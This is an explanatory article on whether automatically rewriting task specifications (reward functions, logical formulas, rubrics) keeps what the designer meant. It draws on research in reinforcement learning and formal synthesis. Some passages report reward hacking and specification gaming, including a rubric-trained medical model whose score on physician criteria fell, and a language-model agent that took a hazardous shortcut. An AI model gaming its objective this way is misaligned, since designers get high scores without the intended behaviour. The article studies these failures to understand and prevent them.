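# Can automated rewriting of a task specification preserve what the designer meant?

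## What is a task specification, and why would it be rewritten automatically?

A task specification is a written statement of what an automated system has to do, in a form that software can use to build, train or grade the system. It may be a logical formula, a reward function (a rule that turns behaviour into numbers) or a rubric (a list of criteria for grading an output). People have mostly written specifications by hand and corrected them when the system failed or misbehaved. Programs now make some of these corrections, including large language models that edit the reward code or the rubric directly. Such an edit can make a previously unlearnable task learnable, but it can also leave the system with a somewhat different task from the one its designer intended.

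The running example is a warehouse robot that must carry a parcel from any starting point to a dock with two bays, A and B, without entering a walkway. The designer also wants the parcel to arrive undamaged but did not write that down. Such omissions are common. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) discusses a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, so it will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. A penalty for knocking over the vase is easy to add, but the room holds many other things the robot should not disturb, and it may not be feasible to list them all.

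### Intent, specification and training signal

The designer's *intent* is what she wants from the robot, whether or not she wrote it down. The *specification* is what she wrote. The *training signal* is the numbers that a learning algorithm receives while the robot practises. In the warehouse, the intent includes keeping the parcel intact, but the specification covers only the bays and the walkway, and the signal might be only a 1 on arrival and a 0 at every other moment.

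In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use a thought experiment to distinguish the task a person wants done from the way they specify it. Alice first chooses a task, then writes a reward function to get Bob, a learning agent, to pursue it. Alice may know far more about the task than Bob can perceive or represent. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the same idea to the prompts people type to AI agents. It treats a prompt as a lossy projection of the user's intent, which leaves out requirements the user never stated, constraints they assumed, and alternatives they rejected without saying so.

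A rewriting program cannot observe the designer's intent either. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes the designer's true objective as unobservable. The program has only the written specification and whatever evidence people supply, such as test runs or human preferences between test runs.

Abel and colleagues note that reward both defines the task and provides the "bread crumbs" that help a learner find a solution, which complicates the step from specification to signal. To speed up learning, a designer might add a small reward for each metre the robot gains towards the dock. The designer must then take some care to keep the robot from collecting these rewards instead of delivering parcels.

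### States, runs, formulas and rubrics

A *state* is a snapshot of everything relevant at one moment, for example the robot at a certain spot with the parcel on board. An *action* is one thing the robot can do in a state, such as driving a metre north. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run, such as the drive from shelf 14 to bay B. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions ("if the aisle ahead is blocked, turn left"). Because wheels slip and people move things, a single policy can produce many trajectories, each with some probability.

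A reward function attaches a number to each step, and learning algorithms usually maximise the *discounted* sum of those numbers:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 on reaching a bay and γ is 0.99. Arriving at step 20 gives a discounted reward of 0.99²⁰, about 0.82, and arriving at step 40 gives about 0.67. Discounting therefore makes shorter routes score higher, although the designer never mentioned speed.

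A *logical specification* has no such gradations. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, define it as a function that maps every trajectory to true or false, and the learner's job is to find the policy with the highest probability of "true". They write specifications in SpectRL, a small formal language. In SpectRL the warehouse task looks roughly like this:

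(achieve at_A or achieve at_B) ensuring off_walkway

A separate *labelling function* determines which floor positions count as at_A or off_walkway. Redrawing those areas changes the task even if the formula stays the same.

Rubrics come from training language models on questions whose answers no program can check. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a rubric as a set of natural-language criteria for a given prompt. A judge, often another model, scores each criterion, and in the simplest scheme the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. A rubric for recordings of the robot might give 5 points for reaching a bay, 4 for staying off the walkway and 1 for finishing within five minutes. A run that reaches a bay within five minutes but cuts across the walkway would earn 6 points out of 10, whereas the formula would evaluate to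 false for the same run.

### The reward an agent learns from and the fitness that judges it

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) gives a reason to doubt that the training signal should match the designer's goal as closely as possible. It separates the reward function, which scores states and drives an agent's learning, from a fitness function, which scores the agent's whole history and represents evolutionary success.

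In one of their simulations, an agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. The experimenters tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst. Only a narrow range of penalties was useful, and 0.04 worked best. Some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent did not eat often enough.

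Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, applied the distinction to engineering, with a designer in place of evolution. Their designer wanted a simulated bird to eat as many worms as possible, but the bird could not see a worm until it stood on the same square. With the designer's goal as its reward, the bird ate about 0.000009 worms per step, far fewer than the 0.006 it would have eaten by moving at random. When the reward also included a bonus for actions it had not tried recently, it ate 0.0745 worms per step. The benefit depends on the agent's limits. In a companion experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a few steps ahead. Once it could plan eight steps ahead, the altered reward no longer helped.

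So a reward that differs from the designer's goal isn't necessarily a bad rewrite. In both experiments, however, the experimenters had the fitness function and could score every candidate reward against it. The warehouse designer has no written fitness function that mentions damage.

### Three failures that prompt a rewrite

**One reason to rewrite a specification is that no controller can meet it.** In reactive synthesis, software constructs a controller directly from a logical formula, which often consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees the controller must deliver. *INPROVF* (2025) explains that, for robot controllers, synthesis treats the specification as a game between the system and its environment, and computes the states from which the system is certain to win. A specification is *realizable* if some controller can meet it whatever the environment does.

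*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) gives the example of an arbiter that shares a communication bus between two devices. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, never grant two at once, and grant nothing while the bus is locked. If the environment may lock the bus forever, no controller can meet all three requirements. The usual fix is to assume that the bus is never locked. This makes the specification formally realizable, but if somebody does lock the bus, the guarantees lapse and the controller may do anything. Georgescu and colleagues warn that designers may choose assumptions because they make synthesis succeed, whether or not they describe the real environment. The warehouse specification has the same weakness, because "from any starting point" includes a corner that the walkway cuts off completely, and no permitted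 route exists from there.

**The specification gives too little guidance to learn from.** A good policy exists, but the learner does not find it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a trade-off between rewards that are easy to optimise but badly aligned with the designer's intent, and rewards that are well aligned but too sparse to learn from, such as a single completion flag. With such a flag, a warehouse robot that starts at the far end of the hall and at first moves randomly will score 0 on nearly every run, and those scores do not show which runs came close. A logical specification can also define its regions too coarsely. Ambadkar and colleagues describe a nine-room building where a robot must pass through a middle area to reach the goal, but part of that area is a trap it cannot escape. A robot that enters the trap has completed the first leg of the task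 as written but can never complete the second.

**The learner exploits the specification.** *Reward hacking* means scoring highly on the written objective without doing what the designer intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 examples. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

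Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) made the idea precise in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A *proxy reward* is a written reward that stands in for the true one. The pair is hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Suppose a robot can clean three rooms, each truly worth 1, but the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although their true rewards are 1 and 2. If the proxy rewards cleaning the bedroom as well as the attic, no such reversal exists. In this small setting, an omission is harmless as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single included room. Such safe omissions are rare. Over the set of all randomised policies, the only unhackable pairs are those in which both rewards rank all policies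 the same way or one of the rewards is constant.

Among recent experiments on language models, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical advice, shows the gap most clearly. It reports that training a small model against a rubric raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in verbose text. An AI judge did the scoring, not clinicians, but two judges from different model families also preferred the untrained model's answers when they saw no rubric.

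The evidence from agents is a little harder to interpret. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models in text versions of the environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), where the reward can differ from a performance score hidden from the agent. In an environment with a hazardous shortcut, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. The prompts did not state the objective, so some of that gap may be due to the model not knowing it. In a boat race, the same model stepped back and forth between two squares to collect reward and never completed a lap. It earned less reward that way (9.4) than a model that drove the course properly (24.1), so its behavior was closer to a failure to find the task than to a successful exploit. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the reward, the gap between reward and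 hidden score widened.

Amodei and colleagues distinguished reward hacking, where a clever solution satisfies the objective but defeats its purpose, from negative side effects, where the objective leaves out something that matters. Under their scheme, a robot that damages parcels by dropping them into bay A from a height is an example of negative side effects. The definition of reward hacking used here covers both, because either way the robot scores perfectly and the designer is unhappy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a similar case in simulated care work. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

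Some of these failures are easier for a program to detect than others. A realizability check finds an impossible specification before anything runs, and a low success rate during training reveals a specification that is too coarse. Reward hacking produces a high score, so a program that rewrites the specification only when the score is low will miss it.

When designers do notice a problem, they usually try to fix it by trial and error, editing the reward, retraining and watching the result. For example, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a traffic controller rewarded for average speed, which may learn to block the on-ramps, so that someone then has to edit the reward to remove that incentive. The main argument for automating this process is their conjecture that it can eventually work by hand but is slow, ad hoc and dependent on expertise that many domain experts lack.

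### Tightening, weakening and re-expressing

*Tightening* a specification means accepting fewer trajectories. If the program replaces "bay A or bay B" with "bay A", every trajectory that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the old one, so the rewrite is a *refinement*. Tightening can help a learner by removing options that don't lead to completing the task, but it can't make an impossible specification achievable, because any controller that met the tighter version would also have met the original.

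*Weakening* a specification allows trajectories that the original rejected. For example, letting the robot cross the walkway when nobody is on it would free the robot from its cut-off corner, but it would also relax a rule the designer explicitly wrote. Some edits allow new trajectories and reject old ones, such as moving a delivery point from bay B to a new bay C. These count as weakenings here because they allow new trajectories.

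Adding "undamaged" to the warehouse formula would tighten it, but so would adding "only on Tuesdays". The reason to prefer "undamaged" has to come from outside the original formula.

*Re-expressing* moves the task into another form, most often from logic into reward. The robot's reward is 1 on arrival, with γ at 0.99, so keeping it off the walkway requires another term, say a penalty of 0.1 for each step there. Suppose the shortcut takes 20 steps, with one step on the walkway at step 10, and the permitted route takes 40. The shortcut is then worth 0.82 minus 0.09, or 0.73, and the permitted route is worth 0.67. The best policy for this reward therefore takes the shortcut and breaks a rule that the formula made absolute. With a penalty of 0.2, the shortcut is worth only 0.64, so the best policy takes the permitted route.

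Better numbers do not always solve the problem. Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no equivalent *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the present step, not on the history. In a version of one of their examples, the robot passes through two aisles, each with a left and a right lane, and any combination is acceptable except right in both. Suppose the three acceptable policies must be equally good and better than any other. Making them equally good requires the right lane to be worth as much as the left in each aisle, which makes taking the right lane twice equally good too. This task can be expressed if the acceptable policies may differ slightly in value, but other tasks still cannot. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward if one exists and report if none does.

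One round of automated rewriting often combines these edits. Ambadkar and colleagues' system, for example, tightens a formula and then translates the result into a reward for the learner. Their proof that nothing in the original specification is lost applies to the tightening step.

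## What could it mean to preserve intent?

The proof by Ambadkar and colleagues uses refinement as its definition of faithfulness, but others are possible. A rewrite might instead have to accept exactly the same trajectories as the original specification, share its best policies, or be close to it by some numerical measure. Or it might have to match the designer's judgments of sample runs. These definitions give different answers even for simple edits to the warehouse task.

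### Refinement

Let φ be the original specification and φ_r a refinement of it, such as "reach bay A" in place of "reach bay A or bay B". Refinement gives a bound on probabilities. A policy and an environment together assign a probability to every set of trajectories. The trajectories that satisfy φ_r are a subset of those that satisfy φ, and a subset cannot be more probable than the set that contains it. For any policy π, therefore,

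P^π[ζ ⊨ φ] ≥ P^π[ζ ⊨ φ_r]

where ζ is a trajectory and ⊨ means "satisfies". If a robot reaches bay A on 95% of its runs, it reaches one of the two bays on at least 95%. The argument makes no assumption about how often wheels slip or aisles fill up, so the bound holds in every environment, and for badly trained policies as well as good ones. It also survives repetition. If φ₂ refines φ₁ and φ₁ refines φ, then φ₂ refines φ, so a hundred rounds of tightening leave the bound intact.

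The bound guarantees little when its right-hand side is small. For example, no trajectory satisfies the specification "be in bay A and bay B at the same moment", so none can satisfy it and violate the original warehouse specification. It therefore refines the original, as it would any other specification. But the bound then guarantees only that the robot will complete the original task with a probability of at least zero.

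Computer scientists met the same oddity when they began to derive programs from specifications step by step. Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988), in *On the Refinement Calculus*, call a specification that demands the impossible a *miracle*. Although a miracle implements any specification, no executable program implements a miracle. An ordinary mistake can introduce one. In one of their examples, the goal is to make x equal to 0 in two steps, and the second step is chosen to be "copy y into x". The first step must then make y equal to 0 while changing only x, which is impossible, yet the derivation is still a valid refinement. Morgan and colleagues therefore define feasibility as a separate property. A specification is feasible if, from every permitted starting state, some final state meets the requirement.

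A program that rewrites the warehouse task could make a similar mistake by adding a stop inside a loading cage in one round and forbidding the cage's only doorway in the next. Both edits are refinements, but together they make the stop unreachable. Ambadkar and colleagues' algorithm guards against this by adopting a refinement only if a policy trained on it succeeds often enough.

The older notion, from the refinement calculus, requires a refined program to work from every initial state that the original covered. Trajectory refinement has no such condition, so "start in the main hall and reach a bay" refines "reach a bay", even though the designer asked for deliveries from any starting point. The bound remains correct, because a run that starts elsewhere counts as a failure under the rewrite. But if someone measures success only on runs that start in the hall, they learn nothing about success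 from other starting points.

Even an achievable refinement can lead to much less success on the original task. Suppose pallets often block the lane to bay A, so that the best policy for reaching A succeeds on 60% of runs, while a policy that may use either bay succeeds on 90%. After the rewrite to "reach bay A", the learner gains nothing by going to B. It may settle on a policy that waits whenever pallets block the lane, which succeeds on only 60% of runs on the original task. A policy that turns to B whenever the lane is blocked could do much better on the original task, but under the rewrite both policies succeed on 60% of runs.

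In general, if π_r is a best policy for φ_r, then

max P^π[ζ ⊨ φ_r] ≤ P^{π_r}[ζ ⊨ φ] ≤ max P^π[ζ ⊨ φ]

where each maximum is over all policies. The loss cannot exceed the gap between the two maxima, which is 0.3 here. The designer usually does not know the larger maximum, since the learner's failure to find a good policy for the original is what prompted the rewrite. The comparison that matters to her may be a different one anyway. If the learner reached only 0.2 when trained on "A or B" and reaches 0.6 when trained on "A", the rewrite has made deliveries more reliable, and the bound guarantees it.

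### Logical equivalence

Two formulas are logically equivalent if exactly the same trajectories satisfy both, which means that each refines the other. Every policy then has the same probability of success under both, in any environment. By this standard, neither "reach bay A" nor the impossible specification is a faithful rewrite of the warehouse task. But an equivalent rewrite cannot change which trajectories the specification accepts, so if no controller can meet the original, none can meet the rewrite, and any loophole in the original remains.

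Such a rewrite can still help a learner. Under the warehouse formula, the robot must "achieve at_A or achieve at_B". The formula is written in SpectRL, which also allows a single combined target, "achieve (at_A or at_B)". The same runs satisfy both versions. An algorithm that trains one policy per target would train two policies for the first version and one for the second.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021) measured an effect of this kind in *Mungojerrie*. Their tool turns a logical objective into rewards using an automaton, a small state machine that tracks a run's progress towards the objective. They compared two automata for the same objective, that either condition x eventually holds forever or condition y keeps recurring forever. The test environment had 108 decision points in two long chains, and chance determined which chain the agent entered. In one chain the agent saw many x's for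 a while but eventually only y's, and in the other it saw many y's for a while but eventually only x's.

Hahn and colleagues expected a long stretch of x's to make an agent using the first automaton commit too early to the "x forever" branch. After 2,000 practice episodes, agents using that automaton had mostly learned strategies that succeeded with probability 0.5. Agents using the second automaton reliably found a strategy that succeeded with probability 1. The researchers built this environment to bring out the difference, so we can infer little from it about how often the choice between equivalent versions matters in practice.

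### Preserving the best policies

Refinement and equivalence both presuppose that a specification accepts or rejects each run. A reward function gives each run a number instead, so neither definition can settle whether a translation from logic into reward is faithful. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, compare specifications by their best policies. In their framework, a specification is anything that gives each policy a value, such as an expected reward or a probability of success. Write M for the environment and Π_opt(M, φ) for the set of policies with the highest possible value under φ. A translation from φ to φ′ preserves optimality if

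Π_opt(M, φ′) ⊆ Π_opt(M, φ)

for every possible set of transition probabilities, that is, however likely each action is to lead to each next state. Every best policy for the rewrite must also be best for the original. The rewrite may exclude some of the original's best policies, which does no harm as long as one remains.

The condition covers all transition probabilities because neither the learner nor the program that writes its reward typically has them at the start. The best policy for "Reach bay A" completes the original task every time in a hall where both lanes are always clear, but not in the hall with the pallets, and one such hall is enough for the rewrite to fail. Alur and colleagues prove that, in some settings, no discounted reward meets the condition even for the plain instruction to reach a target.

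The impossible specification also fails. Every policy satisfies it with probability 0, so all policies tie for best, including one that leaves the robot parked. A rewrite with no best policy, however, passes trivially. Suppose a delivery after n laps of the hall has the value 1 − 1/n. One more lap is always better, so the set of best policies is empty, and the empty set is a subset of every set. Alur and colleagues rule out this case in one of their theorems by requiring that at least one best policy exist.

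In practice, learners often stop short of the optimum. Suppose a rewritten reward is 100 for a delivery and 99 for parking beside the door. In a hall where every attempted delivery succeeds, the best policy delivers, but a learner that comes within 1% of the best score may only have learned to park. If 2% of attempts fail, a delivery attempt averages 98 and parking becomes the best policy. Alur and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, robustness: for any shortfall the designer will accept on the original specification, however small, every policy close enough to optimal on the rewrite must stay within it.

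Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare objectives by how they rank all policies, because the full ranking can guide a learner that never finds the best policy. They examined 17 ways of writing an objective. Among these, linear temporal logic (a standard language for formulas about sequences of events), reward machines (reward functions with a memory) and long-run average rewards can each express a ranking that neither of the other two can. A program that translates a formula into a reward may therefore be unable to preserve the formula's ranking.

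A small simplification of a reward can also reverse which of two outcomes it ranks higher. In the cleaning example of Skalse and colleagues, suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and a simplified reward gives 1 for each room. The simplification creates some ties but never reverses the ranking of two sets of rooms. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the simplified reward ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone (2 against 1), while the true reward ranks the kitchen higher (3 against 2.5).

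### Closeness

A measure of closeness would allow small differences between a rewrite and the original. For formulas, one could count the trajectories on which the two versions disagree. A technique called model counting makes this practical in some cases. But a count gives every disagreement the same weight. Suppose one rewrite of the warehouse task rejects deliveries that take over an hour and another accepts deliveries that cross the walkway. If each disagrees with the original on 1% of trajectories, they are equally close to it by this measure, even though only the second could get somebody hurt.

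Measures for reward functions can avoid this problem by considering how the difference between two functions changes the ranking of policies. *STARC* (2023) introduces a family of distances for which a small value guarantees a similar ranking. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that a distance of 0 means the same order and 1 means the opposite order.

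Comparing two versions on recorded runs can miss differences in situations that the runs don't cover. Suppose a rewrite accidentally leaves a stretch of floor behind a service door out of the walkway area. The current robot never goes there, so the two versions agree on all 1,000 recorded runs. But a robot trained on the rewrite may learn to use the door every time. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states.

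The proxies in the paper's title correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy, such as the current robot. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues restate the definition, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Training on a proxy that looks good on existing data can therefore make the robot worse.

### Fidelity to the text and fidelity to the intent

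Refinement, equivalence, optimality preservation and closeness all judge a rewrite against the original specification, so a rewrite can meet any of these criteria perfectly and still keep an error in the original. The warehouse formula, for example, does not mention damage. A run in which the robot drops the parcel into bay A from a height satisfies the original, every formula equivalent to it, and the refinement "reach bay A". A policy that breaks every parcel can be among the best policies for the original, and so may also be among the best for a rewrite that preserves optimality. A rewrite at distance zero from the original can also allow the damage.

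In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) study language models that turn a natural-language request into a formula. They treat the request as the set of behaviours the user has in mind, and call a formula *sound* if it admits only those behaviours and *complete* if it admits all of them. Ambadkar and colleagues also call their method sound, but they measure soundness against the original specification. Their refinement therefore still admits any unintended runs that the original allowed, unless the tightening happens to remove them. Software can often check whether two formulas are equivalent, but Dai and colleagues note that it cannot check a formula against the intended set, because only the user knows that set.

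An example from Dai and colleagues shows that a language model can get even a short request wrong. The task is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, and to return −1 if there is none. Of 30 formulas the model wrote, only 5 were correct, and 8 shared the same mistake of accepting −1 even when such a position existed, so a majority vote would have chosen a wrong formula. Dai and colleagues instead had the model write the formula in two artificial languages with different building blocks, and accepted the result only if a solver proved the two versions equivalent. Compared with the strongest alternative, this raised the proportion of accepted formulas that were correct by 12.0% on one benchmark and 42.9% on another.

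Scoring the method still required a stand-in for the user's intent, in this case reference outputs and deliberately broken programs. The method itself relies on the wording of the request. If a request does not mention damaged parcels, both formulas may omit them, and the solver will then prove that the two agree.

Strict fidelity to the text can even keep a rewrite from getting closer to the intent. The designer might not mind the robot crossing the walkway at night, when the building is empty. A rewrite that allows this would be closer to her intent, but it weakens her formula, so a method that outputs only refinements cannot produce it. She may also have listed two bays to avoid congestion at either one. A fleet of robots trained on "reach bay A" would then queue there all day, even though each run satisfies her formula.

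*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) makes a related distinction between translating a complete text faithfully into logic and working out what someone meant by an incomplete one. For example, a program asked to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 might keep one 2 or delete both. The request fits either reading, and only the person who made it can say which they wanted.

### Asking the designer

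*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) argues that the user has to confirm that a formal specification matches her intent, because nobody else knows what she intended. The paper describes this requirement as inherent in the problem, not a design choice. It proposes writing the specification in a language close enough to English that a user who cannot program can read and check it.

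But a reader can approve a specification without noticing what it allows. Lahiri gives the example of a formal specification for finding the common elements of two lists, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. An empty result always meets both conditions, so a program could satisfy the specification vacuously by returning nothing. Automated testing found the gap. (Lahiri calls this specification sound but incomplete. He uses the two words the opposite way round from Dai and colleagues, who would call it complete but unsound.)

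Judging examples of behaviour is often easier than judging a formula. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs from a request and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. It then shows the user an input with a proposed output, and she answers "yes", "no" or "undefined". Suppose the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, and she rejects [2, 2] as the answer for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. She evidently wants no repeats, so TiCoder discards the candidates that produce them. In a small study, 15 professional developers correctly evaluated AI-generated code 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it.

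The warehouse designer could judge recordings of the robot in the same way. If one shows the robot dropping a parcel from a height, she will reject the run even though it satisfies her formula. None of the comparisons with the original text could have revealed this problem.

But her verdicts cover only the runs she sees. If a robot damages one parcel in ten and she watches 20 randomly chosen runs, there is a 12% chance that she sees no damage. A robot trained on a rewritten specification may also behave quite differently from the one she approved. Showing her the runs on which candidate specifications give different results, as TiCoder does with programs, makes better use of her time. But if none of the candidates mentions damage, a broken parcel will never make their results differ, and she may never see one.

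## How do formal methods repair a specification that cannot be met?

When no controller can meet a designer's formula, synthesis software cannot give her recordings of a robot to judge. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that such a specification is hard to debug because nobody can run or simulate it. The software has to work out a repair from the formula itself.

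Tightening cannot make an impossible formula achievable, so the tightening method of Ambadkar and colleagues cannot be used here. Unless the robot gains new abilities, every successful repair weakens the formula, and the designer's concern is which extra runs the weaker formula accepts.

### Synthesis as a game

Reactive synthesis treats the task as a game between the environment and the controller. At each step, the environment first sets its variables, such as whether a pallet stands in the aisle, and the controller then sets its own, such as where the robot goes. A specification is *realizable* if the controller has a strategy that satisfies it whatever the environment does. This is a much stronger condition than being *satisfiable*, which requires only that some run satisfies the specification. If a hall has only one aisle and the environment may block it forever, "reach a bay" is satisfiable,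 because the aisle might be clear, but not realizable.

For unrestricted linear temporal logic, the cost of synthesis grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Many repair methods therefore use Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), a fragment of the logic for which synthesis takes time polynomial in the number of states of the game. *Spectra* (2019), which presents a specification language for reactive systems, notes that GR(1) covers most of a well-known catalogue of specification patterns. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) gives the standard form, which in slightly different notation is

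(θᵉ ∧ □ρᵉ ∧ □◇J₁ᵉ ∧ … ∧ □◇Jₘᵉ) → (θˢ ∧ □ρˢ ∧ □◇J₁ˢ ∧ … ∧ □◇Jₙˢ)

The left side contains assumptions about the environment (e), and the right side the system's guarantees (s). Each side has a starting condition θ, rules ρ that apply at every step (□ means "always") and goals J that must be met infinitely often (□◇, "always eventually"). The warehouse designer asked for a single delivery from each starting point, but in GR(1) she would more naturally ask the robot to reach a bay again and again and never enter the walkway.

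### Ruling out the environment's winning moves

Suppose the robot needs two steps to cross the aisle and must never share it with a pallet. The environment can win by leaving a pallet there forever, a plan called a *counterstrategy*. Repair software can rule this out by adding the assumption "the aisle is clear again and again", then run synthesis again. Synthesis still fails, because the environment can clear the aisle for only one step at a time, which is too short for the robot to cross. The software then adds the assumption "if the aisle is clear now, it will be clear at the next step", and synthesis produces a controller.

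But together, these two assumptions mean that once the aisle clears, nobody ever blocks it again. It would have been enough to assume that nobody blocks the aisle while the robot is in it, and warehouse staff could actually keep to that.

Researchers call this loop *assumption refinement* because it tightens the assumptions. The name is confusing because the loop weakens the specification as a whole. The assumptions are on the left of an implication, so the specification now accepts any run on which the environment breaks the new assumption.

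The designer is left with a conditional promise. Let φ be the original specification and A the added assumption. A controller that wins under the repaired specification satisfies φ on every run where A holds, so

P[ζ ⊨ φ] ≥ P[ζ ⊨ A]

If the aisle behaves as assumed on 97% of runs, the robot meets the original specification on at least 97% of runs. The repair guarantees very little if the assumption rarely holds.

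Alur, Moarref and Topcu automate the choice of assumption. Their algorithm turns the counterstrategy into a graph and looks for patterns that hold on every run, such as eventually visiting a certain state or eventually settling into a certain group of states. Negating such a pattern gives a GR(1) assumption that excludes the counterstrategy. The user chooses which variables may appear in the assumptions. The algorithm tries the candidates in turn, computes a new counterstrategy whenever a candidate is not enough, and stops at a depth the user sets.

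In an example from Alur, Moarref and Topcu, the environment controls a "request" and a "clear" signal, and the system controls a "grant" and a "valid" signal. The system must issue a valid grant again and again, but "valid" must be low whenever "clear" is high. The environment can prevent this by holding "clear" high forever. Two of the repairs that the algorithm found imply that the environment never sends "clear". Another assumes only that requests pause again and again, and that "clear" is low at each step without a request and at the step after it. All three make the specification realizable. Alur, Moarref and Topcu warn that banning "clear" may not match the design intent. An engineer who included the signal probably expected the environment to use it.

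If the user chooses the variables, a poor choice can produce assumptions unrelated to the real problem. *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* (Cavezza and Alrajeh, 2016) avoids this choice by using a tool from logic called a Craig interpolant. The method takes one run of the counterstrategy and builds a formula α that describes the run together with the assumptions, and a formula β that states the guarantees for that run. The two formulas contradict each other because the run violates the guarantees. An interpolant is a formula that follows from α, contradicts β and uses only variables that appear in both. It is therefore a short explanation of why the guarantees fail, and its negation supplies candidate assumptions.

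They tried this on a lift that serves three floors. The lift must visit every floor again and again, but may move only when somebody has pressed a button, so the environment wins by never pressing one. The method proposed three alternative repairs:

- Somebody has pressed a button at the start.
- Whenever no button is pressed, one is pressed at the next step.
- Somebody presses a button again and again.

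The original specification already assumed that no button is pressed at the start. Adding the assumption that one is pressed makes the left side of the implication impossible to satisfy, so any controller satisfies the specification vacuously, including one that never moves the lift. Software can catch this mistake by checking that the assumptions are consistent, as the algorithm of Alur, Moarref and Topcu does. Such checks cannot distinguish between the other two, because both are consistent, even though only one allows the building to be quiet overnight.

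Another experiment comes closer to measuring fidelity. Cavezza and Alrajeh took realizable specifications of a communication bus, deleted the assumption that a "ready" signal will always be high again at some later point, and used their method to generate replacement assumptions. All the repairs were related to the deleted assumption. In the version with two devices, one repair required "ready" to be high at least once in every two steps. This is stricter than the original assumption, so a controller built on it might fail in an environment where the signal sometimes takes three steps, which the original allowed.

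Repairs also become too strict when assumptions pile up. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019), in *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications*, return to the request-and-clear protocol. A search first assumes that "clear" is low again and again. The environment can still win by raising "clear" after any step at which "valid" is low, so the search adds the assumption that the environment never does this. The second assumption would have been enough alone, but a search that only adds assumptions keeps the first one too. Their algorithm records which counterstrategies each assumption excludes and discards any assumption that excludes only counterstrategies the others already exclude. In their experiments, the algorithm consistently gave shorter repairs and took little extra time.

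A shorter list requires less of the environment and is easier for an engineer to check, but it can still contain something odd. Because the system controls "valid", the minimal repair lets the controller stop the environment from using "clear" by keeping "valid" low.

### Assumptions that the controller can break

The bound above is useful only if the controller cannot influence whether the assumption holds. If the controller can force the environment to break the assumption, the right-hand side may fall to zero while the controller still formally satisfies the specification. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) gives a minimal example where the software adds the assumption that the system's own output signal eventually goes high. The system then satisfies the specification vacuously by never raising the signal. The paper's remedy is to accept an assumption only if some environment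 could satisfy it whatever the system does.

The problem can arise from a sensible assumption. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, synthesize controllers for robots whose actions may fail. One example is a coffee maker that grinds beans and then brews. If the grinder may fail every time, no controller can guarantee coffee, so the designer wants to assume that repeated attempts eventually succeed.

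A simple version of this assumption, which covers only the moments when the machine is grinding, is too weak. If the machine does anything between attempts, such as logging the failure, the environment can make every attempt fail and still satisfy the assumption. The natural correction is to add a "pending" flag that is set when grinding starts and cleared only when it succeeds. The assumption becomes that, again and again, either the flag is clear or grinding succeeds at the next step. But if grinding fails once and the controller never tries again, the flag stays set forever and no later grind succeeds, so the assumption is false and the controller no longer has to make coffee.

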